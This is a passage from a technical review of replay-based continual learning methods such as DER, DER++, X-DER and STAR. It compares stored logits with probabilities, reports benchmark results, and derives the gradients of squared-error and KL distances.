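In a deep network, the labels no longer cancel exactly. Let *h*_w(*x*) be the logit that the network computes with weights *w*. Leaving out the δ terms, Khan and Swaroop show that the gradient of the penalty *P* is

$$\nabla P(w) = \nabla L(w) - \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \nabla h_w(x)\,\big[p_{w_*}(x)-y\big]$$

In logistic regression, ∇*h*_w(*x*) is *x* whatever the weights are, so the sum on the right is zero at the old minimum and stays zero. In a deep network, ∇*h*_w(*x*) changes as the weights move, so the sum becomes nonzero and introduces an error.

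The error stays small if the weights stay close to *w*\*. It vanishes if the old network fitted its training data perfectly, because *p*_w\*(*x*) then equals *y* for every example. But the stored probabilities are then the same as the labels, so the perfect fit that makes the gradient argument work also removes the information argument for storing probabilities instead of labels.

Khan and Swaroop think the extra term might even be useful. It is largest for the examples that the old network fitted badly, and it pushes the new network away from them, which could leave it with an easier problem. This might help explain why a distilled network sometimes does better than one trained from scratch. However, in their experiments the method worked less well in larger networks. When they trained a network on 90% of CIFAR-10 and then added the other 10%, their method beat replay with labels but remained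 behind full retraining, even with half of the old data in memory. Dividing the old logits by a temperature, a standard trick in distillation, improved the result.

DER also doesn't meet the condition that the old training has finished, because it records logits throughout each task. If a program trains for 50 passes over each task and offers images to the reservoir at every step, about a tenth of a task's stored entries come from the first five passes.

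Targets recorded early in training can cause errors even in logistic regression. In the case with four old examples, suppose the program had recorded its targets when the model still predicted 0.5 for everything. If new training later brings the model back to 0.5, the penalty's gradient is zero, whereas the gradient on the old data would be −1. The penalty would then hold the model at a prediction it had already improved on.

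Buzzega and colleagues acknowledge that storing such logits seems counterintuitive, but they found that it didn't hurt accuracy. They also link it to better calibration and to flatter minima, meaning solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. The label term in DER++ also reduces the problem. In ten-task CIFAR-100 tests by Boschini and colleagues, DER++ beat DER by about 1.7 points with buffers of 500 and 2,000.

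### Logits that go out of date

The label term can correct a stored target that favours the wrong class, but it can't add similarities to classes the old network hadn't yet seen. Until a class arrives, cross-entropy on the other classes keeps pushing its score down, so the target stored for an image has low scores for all later classes, even those the image resembles.

Boschini (2023), in *Rehearsal-Based Methods for Continual Learning*, shows the effect with mice, hamsters and shrews, three classes in CIFAR-100. A network trained jointly on all the classes gives pictures of mice fairly high scores for both hamster and shrew. In the usual task order, hamsters arrive in the third task, mice in the fifth and shrews in the seventh. A version of DER++ with a correction for recency bias learned that mice look like hamsters, but not that they look like shrews. When the task order was reversed,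 it learned the similarity with shrews but not the one with hamsters.

Stored logits also carry the recency bias the model had when they were recorded. This bias is strong in DER++. After the fifth task of CIFAR-100, 59% of its errors on images from earlier tasks were predictions of fifth-task classes. Each image enters the buffer while its own task is current, so its stored logits tend to favour that task's classes over earlier and later ones.

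When Deng and colleagues stopped matching the scores for later classes, which contain no real information, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 37.6% to 22.5%. When they kept the penalty on those scores but replaced all the stored values with a constant, −2, accuracy stayed within one point of the original.

The particular values therefore hardly matter, but keeping the scores for newer classes low on old pictures, as the penalty does, matters a great deal. This mostly counteracts task recency bias. Deng and colleagues checked this in a separate set of runs by adding a single number to the scores of the last task's classes after training, which corrects the bias without changing how the network ranks classes within a task. With this correction, removing the later-class scores led to a drop of 1.8 points instead of 14.9, while the drop from shuffling the scores of known classes barely changed,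 from 4.3 points to 4.0.

These results weaken the information argument, because much of DER++'s lead over experience replay on this benchmark seems to come from suppressing newer classes, which neither argument predicts. With the same correction applied to every method, DER still beat experience replay by 4.8 points and DER++ beat it by 5.7, so the stored outputs also help in other ways.

### How X-DER rewrites stored logits

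Boschini and colleagues designed eXtended Dark Experience Replay (X-DER) to bring the stored logits up to date. The network can only judge how much an old picture resembles a new class once it has seen that class, so the program fills in the missing scores later. When it draws an old picture from the buffer during a new task, it does the following:

1. Run the picture through the network, as replay requires anyway, and take the logits for the new task's classes.
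2. Find the largest of these new logits, and look up the stored logit for the picture's correct class.
3. Multiply the stored logit by 0.75 and divide the result by the largest new logit. If this gives more than 1, use 1 instead.
4. Multiply all the new logits by this factor and write them into the buffer, replacing the old scores for those classes.

The scores for classes the network had learned when it stored the picture do not change. The program repeats the update each time it draws the picture during the task, and once more at the end.

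For example, suppose a buffered picture of a cat has stored logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 each for cow and horse. During the task with cows and horses, the network gives it 6 for cow and 2 for horse. The scaling factor is 0.75 × 4 / 6 = 0.5, so the program stores 3 for cow and 1 for horse. The stored target now shows that this cat looks more like a cow than a horse, and cat still has the highest score. Without the scaling, the program would have stored 6 for cow, and the network's bias towards the new classes would have made the target favour cow over cat.

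X-DER keeps the original scores for old classes and takes only the missing scores from the current network, so it combines the strengths of stored logits with those of a saved network like iCaRL's.

X-DER also computes the cross-entropy for new pictures over the current task's classes alone, so that training on them doesn't push down the scores of old classes. It limits how high the scores of other classes can rise, and adds a loss that prepares the outputs for classes still to come. Comparing X-DER with and without rewriting shows how much the rewriting adds. The table gives final average accuracy, in per cent. NTU-60 consists of recordings of human movement, and the network has to recognise the action in each one.

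| Benchmark | Buffer | DER++ | X-DER without rewriting | X-DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 500 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 2,000 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 2,000 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 5,000 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| NTU-60, 6 tasks | 500 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 64.9 |

Rewriting added about 7 points to final accuracy with the buffers of 500 and between 0.3 and 2.6 points with the larger ones. However, forgetting rose in all three tests with larger buffers. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 pictures, for example, it went from 9.2 to 12.6 points even though final accuracy was higher.

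The buffer-only test also supports this, since new networks trained on X-DER's final buffers did about 6% better on average than those trained on DER++'s. Boschini and colleagues also measured how well each method captures similarities between classes. They ignored the network's top answer for each test picture and checked whether the remaining probability went to classes of the same broad type, such as other small mammals. With a buffer of 500, the error on this test was 0.71 for experience replay, 0.67 for DER++, 0.64 for X-DER without rewriting and 0.57 for the full method. However, a version of experience replay that reduces recency bias but uses no soft targets had an error of 0.63. Some of the apparent gain in similarity information may therefore come from lower recency bias.

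Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the updated scores are informative. Replacing X-DER's updated scores for later classes with a constant lowered performance by 6.4 points, whereas doing the same to DER++'s original scores for those classes caused almost no loss.

X-DER adds images to the buffer only at the end of each task, so their logits come from a network that has finished learning that task. This deals with the problem of targets recorded early in training, but makes X-DER less general than DER because the program has to know where each task ends.

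### Probabilities or logits

The derivation's remaining condition is that the penalty compares probabilities, but DER and X-DER compare logits. Squared error on the outputs is the right penalty for a network originally trained with squared error, such as one that predicts a temperature. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the derived penalty is the cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities.

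The two penalties weight examples differently. For small changes in a two-class model, the true gradient scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the old prediction, so the same shift in the logit produces a gradient about 25 times larger when *p* is 0.5 than when it is 0.99. Squared error on logits gives both shifts the same gradient, so it holds confident predictions in place much more strongly than the lost data would have.

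Buzzega and colleagues give two reasons for matching logits rather than probabilities. The first is that matching probabilities amounts to matching logits under certain assumptions, mainly that the method first divides the logits by a high temperature, which DER doesn't do. The second is that softmax discards information. If a well-trained network gives an image of a cat logits of 12 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck, the probabilities are 0.9996, 0.0003 and 0.00002. Training on these probabilities is almost the same as training on the label, while the logits still show that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

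The gradient argument is a reason to match probabilities, while the information argument is a reason to match logits when the old network was very confident. Bhat and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty.

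## How much forgetting the penalty prevents

The main accuracy results for DER and DER++ come from Buzzega and colleagues, who compared both methods with eleven others. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet they trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from random weights. On the digit benchmarks they used a much smaller network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They averaged results over ten runs with different starting weights and tuned each method's settings on a held-out tenth of the training data.

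On every benchmark except MNIST-360, all methods used the same batch size and so made the same number of weight updates. DER++ still does more computation per update than ER.

### Gains at different buffer sizes

The table gives final average accuracy, in per cent, when the network has to work without the task's identity.

| Benchmark | Buffer | ER | DER | DER++ | Gain of DER++ over ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
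| Sequential CIFAR-10 | 200 | 44.79 | 61.93 | 64.88 | 20.1 |
| Sequential CIFAR-10 | 500 | 57.74 | 70.51 | 72.70 | 15.0 |
| Sequential CIFAR-10 | 5,120 | 82.47 | 83.81 | 85.24 | 2.8 |
| Sequential Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 8.49 | 11.87 | 10.96 | 2.5 |
| Sequential Tiny-ImageNet | 500 | 9.99 | 17.75 | 19.38 | 9.4 |
| Sequential Tiny-ImageNet | 5,120 | 27.40 | 36.73 | 39.02 | 11.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 200 | 85.01 | 90.04 | 90.43 | 5.4 |
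| Rotated MNIST | 500 | 88.91 | 92.24 | 92.77 | 3.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | 5,120 | 93.45 | 94.14 | 94.65 | 1.2 |

A buffer of 200 images holds 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At that size, adding stored outputs to ER, which gives DER++, raises accuracy by 20 points but still leaves it 27 points below joint training. Methods that protect old weights instead of replaying old images, such as online elastic weight consolidation, scored about 19.5%, no better than plain sequential training.

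With 5,120 stored pictures, the gain on CIFAR-10 falls to 2.8 points. Buzzega and colleagues' forgetting figures help explain why. They average forgetting over the first four of the five tasks, so adding four-fifths of it to the final accuracy gives a method's best accuracy on each task, averaged over all five. For ER with 200 stored pictures, this is 44.8 + 0.8 × 61.2 = 93.8%. The table shows the same calculation for each buffer size.

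| Buffer | Forgetting, ER | Forgetting, DER++ | Accuracy at its best, ER | Accuracy at its best, DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 61.2 | 32.6 | 93.8 | 91.0 |
| 500 | 45.4 | 22.4 | 94.0 | 90.6 |
| 5,120 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 93.7 | 91.1 |

DER++ cuts forgetting roughly in half at every buffer size, but it scores about 3 points lower on each new task. With a buffer of 200 pictures, it prevents a loss of 29 points on each old task, which far outweighs the lower score on new tasks. With 5,120 pictures, it prevents a loss of only 7 points, and the 3-point drop offsets a good part of that gain.

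Because of this trade-off, forgetting alone can be misleading. With 200 stored pictures, iCaRL forgot less than DER++ (28.7 points against 32.6), but its final accuracy was only 49.0% because it never learned the tasks as well.

ER itself forgets less with a larger buffer because it repeats each picture less often. It draws one buffered picture for every new one, so a task of 10,000 pictures and 50 passes involves 500,000 draws. Each stored picture therefore comes up about 2,500 times with 200 slots and about 100 times with 5,120. A network can memorise 200 pictures and their labels and still lose the ability to classify other pictures of the same classes. Pomponi and colleagues observed this with a buffer of 500.

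On Tiny-ImageNet, the gain instead grows with the buffer, from 2.5 to 11.6 points, probably because the dataset has 200 classes. A buffer of 200 holds about one picture per class, too few for any kind of replay to work well, while a buffer of 5,120 holds about 26. CIFAR-10 has a similar number, 20 per class, with a buffer of 200, and its gain there is also large. The number of pictures per class therefore seems to matter more than the size of the buffer, and the stored outputs help most at around 20 to 50 per class.

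When the buffer is so small that reservoir sampling leaves out whole classes, DER++ performs better than ER. Buzzega and colleagues suspect that the outputs stored for other images still contain some information about the missing classes. For example, if the buffer has lost every cat but kept a few dogs, the cat scores stored with those dogs give the network some information about what cats look like.

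The gain also shrinks as the buffer grows when the classes stay the same. On Permuted MNIST, a domain-incremental benchmark in which each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way, DER++ beat ER by 11.2 points with 200 stored images and by 2.4 with 5,120. On MNIST-360, a stream without marked task boundaries, DER's lead over ER fell from 6.0 points with the smallest buffer to 0.8 with the largest.

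### The task-incremental version

When the model is given each picture's task, the stored outputs make almost no difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 200 stored pictures, plain replay (ER) reached 91.19%, DER 91.40% and DER++ 91.92%, differences no larger than the variation between runs. With 5,120, plain replay was the most accurate, at 96.98% against 95.43% for DER and 96.12% for DER++.

There is little forgetting to prevent in this setting. The network only has to choose between two classes it learned together, so it doesn't matter if it gives a cat a high score for "truck". Even plain sequential training gets about 61% right, and ER with 200 stored pictures forgets 7.1 points here instead of 61.2. With 5,120 pictures, ER forgets 0.3 points and DER++ forgets 1.2.

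Buzzega and colleagues attribute this to DER's strength in learning how classes from different tasks relate, which the network doesn't need here. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that much of DER++'s lead over ER on CIFAR-100 comes from keeping the scores of newer classes low on old pictures. Those scores have no effect when the network only compares classes within a task.

Some of the gain remains on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, where each task has 20 classes, DER++ led ER by 2.6 to 3.3 points even when the task's identity was available. Similarities between classes in the same task may explain this.

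### The failure of Function Distance Regularization

Function Distance Regularization (FDR) did worse than ER on class-incremental CIFAR-10, even though it also matches stored outputs on buffered images. Its accuracy fell as the buffer grew, from 30.91% with 200 images to 28.71% with 500 and 19.70% with 5,120. The last figure is about the same as for plain sequential training.

With the task's identity available, FDR still scored 94.32% with 5,120 stored pictures, so its networks could still tell apart the classes within each task. Without it, they assigned nearly every picture from earlier tasks to one of the two newest classes, an extreme case of task recency bias. FDR worked normally on other benchmarks, scoring 94.19% on Rotated MNIST with the largest buffer, level with DER, and 28.97% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly above ER.

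FDR stores outputs at the end of each task. Buzzega and colleagues conclude that a method loses nothing by storing them throughout training instead. They also found that FDR's solutions were the most fragile. When they added random noise to the weights of the trained networks, the loss rose fastest for FDR, more slowly for ER, and slowest for DER and DER++. A second measure of fragility was especially high for FDR with 5,120 pictures, which they suggest could be linked to its collapse.

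The comparison is between complete methods, so it can't show that the time of recording caused the failure. X-DER is evidence against that explanation, since it also records outputs at the end of each task and still beats DER++ on CIFAR-100. But X-DER has separate loss terms that limit recency bias, the tendency to favour the newest classes. The safest conclusion is that matching stored outputs doesn't prevent forgetting if nothing limits that bias.

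### Guarding against future weight changes

If fragile solutions forget more, training the network to be less fragile could reduce forgetting. *STAR* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using an extra loss term that works alongside any replay method. The term penalises differences between the network's present outputs and those it might give after future training, whereas DER compares present outputs with past ones.

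Nobody knows in advance how future training will change the weights, so STAR prepares for the worst change within a small distance. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{STAR}(\theta) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le d}\ \sum_{x\in\mathcal{M}^*}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,q_{\theta+\delta}(x)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for a change to them, and *d* for the largest change allowed. 𝓜\* contains the buffered pictures that the network currently classifies correctly, and *q* is its vector of probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. One training step runs as follows:

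1. Draw a batch from the buffer and keep the pictures that the network classifies correctly.
2. Add a little random noise to the weights. Without it the divergence would be exactly zero and its gradient would give no direction.
3. Compute the gradient of the divergence and move the weights in the direction that increases it. The size of the move in each layer is a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights.
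4. At these shifted weights, compute the gradient again.
5. Go back to the original weights and update them against this gradient, combined with the usual gradient from ER, DER++ or another replay method.

The table gives final average accuracy, in per cent, in the class-incremental setting. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have five tasks each and miniImageNet has 20.

| Benchmark | Buffer | ER | ER with STAR | DER++ | DER++ with STAR |
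|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.39 | 51.50 | 57.65 | 61.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 44.79 | 59.30 | 64.88 | 68.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 57.74 | 70.70 | 72.70 | 76.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 14.35 | 19.64 | 25.11 | 27.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 19.66 | 29.64 | 37.13 | 39.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 36.76 | 44.65 | 52.08 | 53.24 |
| miniImageNet | 1,000 | 8.37 | 11.83 | 18.02 | 22.40 |
| miniImageNet | 2,000 | 16.49 | 16.64 | 23.44 | 28.19 |
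| miniImageNet | 5,000 | 24.17 | 25.83 | 30.43 | 33.36 |

STAR adds between 1.2 and 4.8 points to DER++. It adds much more to ER on both CIFAR benchmarks, which suggests that STAR and DER++'s penalty on stored outputs prevent some of the same forgetting there. On CIFAR-10 with 500 stored pictures, ER with STAR reaches 70.70%, about the same as DER, without storing any outputs.

The size of the gain over DER++ is uncertain. The baseline figures for CIFAR-10 with 200 and 500 stored pictures match those in Buzzega and colleagues' table, so they probably come from there. In two of Eskandar and colleagues' further experiments, DER++ alone scored 62.97% and 65.07% with 200 stored pictures, a spread of more than half the 3.7-point gain. STAR also needs two extra gradient computations per step, and DER++ didn't get the same extra computing time in the comparison.

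The direction of the weight change matters. On CIFAR-10 with 500 buffered pictures, replacing the worst-case change with a random one of the same size lowered the accuracy of DER++ with STAR from 76.52% to 72.51%. Applying STAR to new pictures instead of buffered ones lowered it much more, to 34.06%, whereas DER++ alone reached 73.05% in that experiment. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that this version stops protecting old outputs once the task changes, and that outputs on new pictures aren't yet worth preserving.

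### A single pass through the data

Buzzega and colleagues' main results come from 50 passes over each CIFAR-10 task and 100 over each Tiny-ImageNet task. With a single pass, DER++ still beat ER by 2.8 to 4.3 points on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, its lead was under half a point at every buffer size.

A more recent comparison found that the penalty prevented even less forgetting. In *DLER*, Lin, Feng and Lee (2026) trained a slimmed-down ResNet-18 from random weights, using each new picture only once. They averaged ten runs with different class orders and tried four buffer sizes on each dataset. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest buffers.

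| Benchmark | Buffer | ER | DER++ | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 100 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 1,000 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 23.1 |
| miniImageNet, 10 tasks | 200 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| miniImageNet, 10 tasks | 2,000 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 24.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 400 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 4,000 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 17.9 |

DER++ was about level with plain replay on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, and below it on Tiny-ImageNet at all four sizes. Most of the differences are within the margin of error.

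One likely reason is the quality of the targets. In a single pass, DER++ stores the network's output for each picture before the network has trained on it. With 50 passes, most stored outputs come from a network that has already trained on the picture many times. The networks in this test also learned little for a penalty to preserve. Training on shuffled data from all tasks in one pass reached only 17% to 18%.

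ER-ACE is a version of ER that leaves old classes out of the loss on new images, so learning new classes doesn't lower the old classes' scores. It beat DER++ in every test by Lin and colleagues, usually by several points, and it stores no outputs. When training is this short, reducing recency bias directly seems to work better than matching old outputs.

### Chest X-rays and pre-trained networks

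DER++ remains a common baseline, including on medical data. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, tested it on detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays from four hospitals, with the data arriving one hospital at a time. The share of patients with the disease ranged from 5.5% to 50% across hospitals, and the scanners and patient populations also differed. The buffer held 32 X-rays per hospital, or 128 by the end.

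Narayanan and colleagues compared DER++ with three methods that rely on pretraining. InfLoRA and L2P start from a large image network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of everyday photographs, and adjust only small added parts for each task. Neither keeps any old pictures. The third method, Latent Concept PFN, which they introduce, is trained in advance on related data, and its weights then stay fixed. It classifies each new picture by comparing it with stored, labelled examples.

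The table gives final average accuracy over five runs, in per cent. For X-rays, it gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients with and without tuberculosis.

| Method | Rotated MNIST, 5 rotations | Split MNIST | Chest X-rays | Forgetting on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 91.8 | 74.9 | 77.7 | 7.4 |
| InfLoRA | 95.8 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 0.0 |
| L2P | 81.3 | 47.1 | 64.2 | 12.8 |
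| Latent Concept PFN | 78.9 | 79.4 | 74.9 | 0.5 |

DER++ came second on all three benchmarks. InfLoRA beat it where the classes stay the same, but DER++ did better on class-incremental Split MNIST, where replay lets a network compare digits from different tasks. Latent Concept PFN forgot much less than DER++ on the X-rays but was less accurate overall.

DER++ was still competitive with a small buffer in this test, but there was no plain replay baseline, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from the stored outputs and how much from replaying labelled images.

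### Equal computing budgets

The strongest negative result comes from *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), which limits computing time instead of storage. The paper argues that this is closer to real use. It estimates that storing all of CLEAR, a large continual learning dataset, costs at most six cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about 100 dollars.

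The first test started from a ResNet-50 that had already learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, then added 1,000 more classes in 20 stages of 60,000 pictures each. Every old picture stayed available. At each stage, a method could make 400 weight updates on batches of 1,500 pictures. That is 600,000 pictures, or between a quarter and half of all the data so far. A second test used photographs of landmarks in the order people had uploaded them.

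Prabhu and colleagues compared four losses that match old outputs, including the squared error that DER uses, with a baseline that spent its whole budget on images drawn at random from everything stored so far. None of the four beat the baseline, and neither did any of the other continual learning techniques in the study. The gap widened as the budget shrank.

In this test, all the old data is available, so the network doesn't train repeatedly on a few pictures per class, which is the problem stored outputs are best at solving. Buzzega and colleagues' results already show that the gain from stored outputs is small once the buffer holds hundreds of pictures per class. The test doesn't rule out a gain when storage is scarce, but it is a good reason to prefer plain replay when an organisation can keep its old data and computing time is the main constraint.

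### Language models

In the two-task experiment in *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation*, soft targets led to less forgetting than hard ones on identical replay text. They also gave a lower final loss on unseen examples, averaged over both tasks (0.237 against 0.291). The loss on the second task was slightly lower too (0.314 against 0.332), so the reduction in forgetting didn't come with worse learning of the new task. Replaying the real stored answers gave a higher final loss than either, at 0.336.

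That experiment used a small model with 219 million weights and short invented facts. The same comparison on ordinary instructions, such as answering questions and summarising, gave mixed results. Soft targets lowered the final loss from 3.973 to 3.594 with Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 2.286 to 2.281 with the 219-million-weight model. Accuracy hardly differed between soft and hard targets in either model, at 56.4% against 56.2% for Qwen3 and 10.0% against 10.4% for the smaller model. The soft targets seem to have kept the probabilities closer to their earlier values without making many more answers correct.

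On TRACE, a sequence of eight different language tasks, the full method with soft targets averaged 64.5 points with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Replay of stored examples averaged 62.6, and training without replay averaged 59.7. Scores varied by about 2 points between runs, so the method's 1.9-point lead over replay could be due to chance.

Matching old outputs can preserve the format of a model's answers without preserving their correctness. In one test, models learned to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then trained on summarising and creative writing. After this later training, Qwen3-1.7B gave 89.4% of its answers in the required format with the soft-target method and 0.3% without any replay. But its share of correct answers, 46.2% just after the mathematics training, fell to 24.0% with the method and 30.4% without it. With Qwen3-0.6B, the method made almost no difference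 to correctness. In a separate archived run with the 4-billion-weight model, however, the method kept 74.3% of answers correct, compared with 8.4% without it.

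## Which distance to use between old and new outputs

DER measures the drift between old and new outputs as squared error on logits, while the language-model methods mostly compare probabilities. The choice can matter as much as having a penalty at all. Bhat and colleagues added different penalties to the same replay program on Sequential Tiny-ImageNet, with a buffer of 500 images. Plain experience replay (ER) scored 10.08%. Squared error raised this to 18.04%, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities raised it only to 10.22%. Differences between the gradients of the two losses may explain the gap.

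### Six distances and their gradients

Let *h*ₖ be the network's present logit for class *k*, *z*ₖ the stored logit, *d*ₖ = *h*ₖ − *z*ₖ the gap between them, and *N* the number of classes. Four of the distances work directly on the gaps. Each line below defines a distance and then gives its gradient with respect to *h*ₖ:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_1&=\sum_j \lvert d_j\rvert, & \text{gradient}&=\operatorname{sign}(d_k)\\
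L_2&=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j d_j^2}, & \text{gradient}&=d_k/L_2\\
L_\infty&=\max_j\lvert d_j\rvert, & \text{gradient}&=\operatorname{sign}(d_k)\ \text{for the largest gap, 0 for the rest}\\
\mathrm{MSE}&=\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j d_j^2, & \text{gradient}&=2d_k/N
\end{aligned}$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so all four distances pull logits back towards their stored values. L1 pushes every drifted logit equally hard, however far it has moved. Mean squared error (MSE) pushes each logit in proportion to its gap from the stored value. L2 does the same, but scales the vector of pushes to a fixed length. L∞ pushes only the logit with the largest gap, until another gap becomes larger.

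The push from MSE fades as the logits approach their stored values, while the other three keep their full strength until the gap closes. This matters because the label term always pushes the correct class's logit up a little. With 200 classes and a weight of 1, MSE needs a gap of 5 to cancel a label push of 0.05. An L1 penalty with the same weight cancels that push immediately, so the logit stays at its stored value. However, steps of constant size overshoot a nearby target, so the logit can jump back and forth around it.

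The KL divergence compares the stored probabilities *q* with the present probabilities *p*. It isn't symmetric, so there are two versions:

$$\begin{aligned}
D(q\Vert p)&=\sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}, & \text{gradient}&=p_k-q_k\\
D(p\Vert q)&=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}, & \text{gradient}&=p_k\Big(\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}-D(p\Vert q)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Researchers call *D*(*q*‖*p*), with the target *q* first, forward KL, and *D*(*p*‖*q*) reverse KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of distillation in language models, derives both gradients. The forward gradient is the difference between the two probabilities, and the reverse gradient has an extra factor of *p*ₖ. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) points out that as *p*ₖ falls to zero, the reverse gradient vanishes, while the forward gradient approaches −*q*ₖ and keeps raising the logit.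 This is a serious weakness of reverse KL for preventing forgetting, since a forgotten class is one whose probability has fallen close to zero.

Reverse KL also becomes infinite if a stored probability is zero where the current one isn't, so it works with top-*k* targets only if the comparison covers just the kept tokens.

### A forgotten cat

Suppose the buffer holds a picture of a cat with logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 each for cow and horse, which softmax turns into 94% for cat and 5% for dog. After more training, the network's logits for the picture, in the same order, are 2, 1, 0 and 6, so it classifies the cat as a horse with 97% confidence. The gaps, new minus old, are −3, −1, 0 and 6. The table gives the value of each distance and its push on each logit, which is the negative gradient.

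| Distance | Value | Cat | Dog | Cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| L2 | 6.78 | +0.44 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.88 |
| L∞ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| MSE | 11.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Forward KL | 3.80 | +0.92 | +0.04 | +0.004 | −0.97 |
| Reverse KL | 4.81 | +0.16 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.21 |

All six distances lower the horse logit. L∞ changes only that logit until the horse gap has shrunk to 3, the size of the cat gap. Forward KL acts almost entirely on cat and horse, the two classes whose probabilities have changed most. Reverse KL has a higher value than forward KL here, but its gradients on the cat and horse logits are four to six times smaller.

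Reverse KL corrects larger errors even more weakly. If the horse logit rises from 6 to 12, reverse KL increases only from 4.81 to 5.06, and its gradient magnitude on that logit drops from 0.21 to 0.001, while that of forward KL is still 0.99. Reverse KL is nearly flat there because it is close to its maximum, the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest stored probability.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that the gradient of forward KL vanishes only when the two distributions agree, while the gradient of reverse KL can be arbitrarily small even when they hardly overlap.

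### A change that softmax almost removes

Suppose the stored logits for another cat are 12, 4, 0 and 0, and the current ones are 12, 0, 0 and 4. The network used to rank dog second and now ranks horse second. L1 is 8, L∞ is 4 and MSE is 8, not far below the MSE of 11.5 for the forgotten cat. MSE pushes the dog logit up and the horse logit down, each with a strength of 2.

The KL divergence is 0.0013 in either direction. Both sets of logits give cat a probability of 99.97%, so they differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.03%. The forward KL gradient on the dog and horse logits has a magnitude of 0.0003, about 6,000 times smaller than the MSE gradient.

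A larger weight on the penalty wouldn't solve this. Forward KL pushes the horse logit about 3,000 times harder for the first picture, the forgotten cat, than for the second, so a weight large enough to protect the second picture's similarities would let the first dominate training. With MSE, the pushes are 3 for the first picture and 2 for the second.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, describe the same problem with handwritten digits. The tiny probabilities that show whether a particular 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7 barely affect the cross-entropy loss. Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana's group with the earlier solution of matching logits by squared error. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) recommends squared error on logits for the same reason, and Buzzega and colleagues cite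 that paper when they choose squared error for DER.

### When KL divergence becomes squared error

Hinton and colleagues proposed another remedy, which is to divide both sets of logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, so the small probabilities get larger. It also shrinks the gradient by about τ², so they multiply the loss by τ² to compensate. The gradient of forward KL is then

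$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_k}\,\tau^2 D(q^{\tau}\Vert p^{\tau})=\tau\,(p^{\tau}_k-q^{\tau}_k)$$

where *p* and *q* with a superscript τ are the probabilities at that temperature. When τ is much larger than the logits, *h*ₖ/τ is small, and the exponential of a small number *x* is approximately 1 + *x*. This gives

$$p^{\tau}_k\approx\frac{1+h_k/\tau}{N+\sum_j h_j/\tau}$$

Now assume that the logits for each picture add up to zero, both for the stored and for the present outputs. The denominator becomes *N*, and

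$$\tau\,(p^{\tau}_k-q^{\tau}_k)\approx\tau\left(\frac{1+h_k/\tau}{N}-\frac{1+z_k/\tau}{N}\right)=\frac{h_k-z_k}{N}$$

This is half the gradient of MSE, so at very high temperatures the two losses train the network in the same way.

For the cat whose second-place class changed from dog to horse, forward KL pushes the dog logit with a strength of 0.0003 at a temperature of 1, 0.28 at 4 and 0.88 at 20, approaching 1 as the temperature increases further. A moderate temperature therefore recovers much of the lost signal.

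The zero-sum assumption doesn't always hold. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, show that without it the loss becomes

$$\lim_{\tau\to\infty}\tau^2D(q^{\tau}\Vert p^{\tau})=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_j(h_j-z_j)^2-\frac{1}{2N^2}\Big(\sum_j h_j-\sum_j z_j\Big)^2$$

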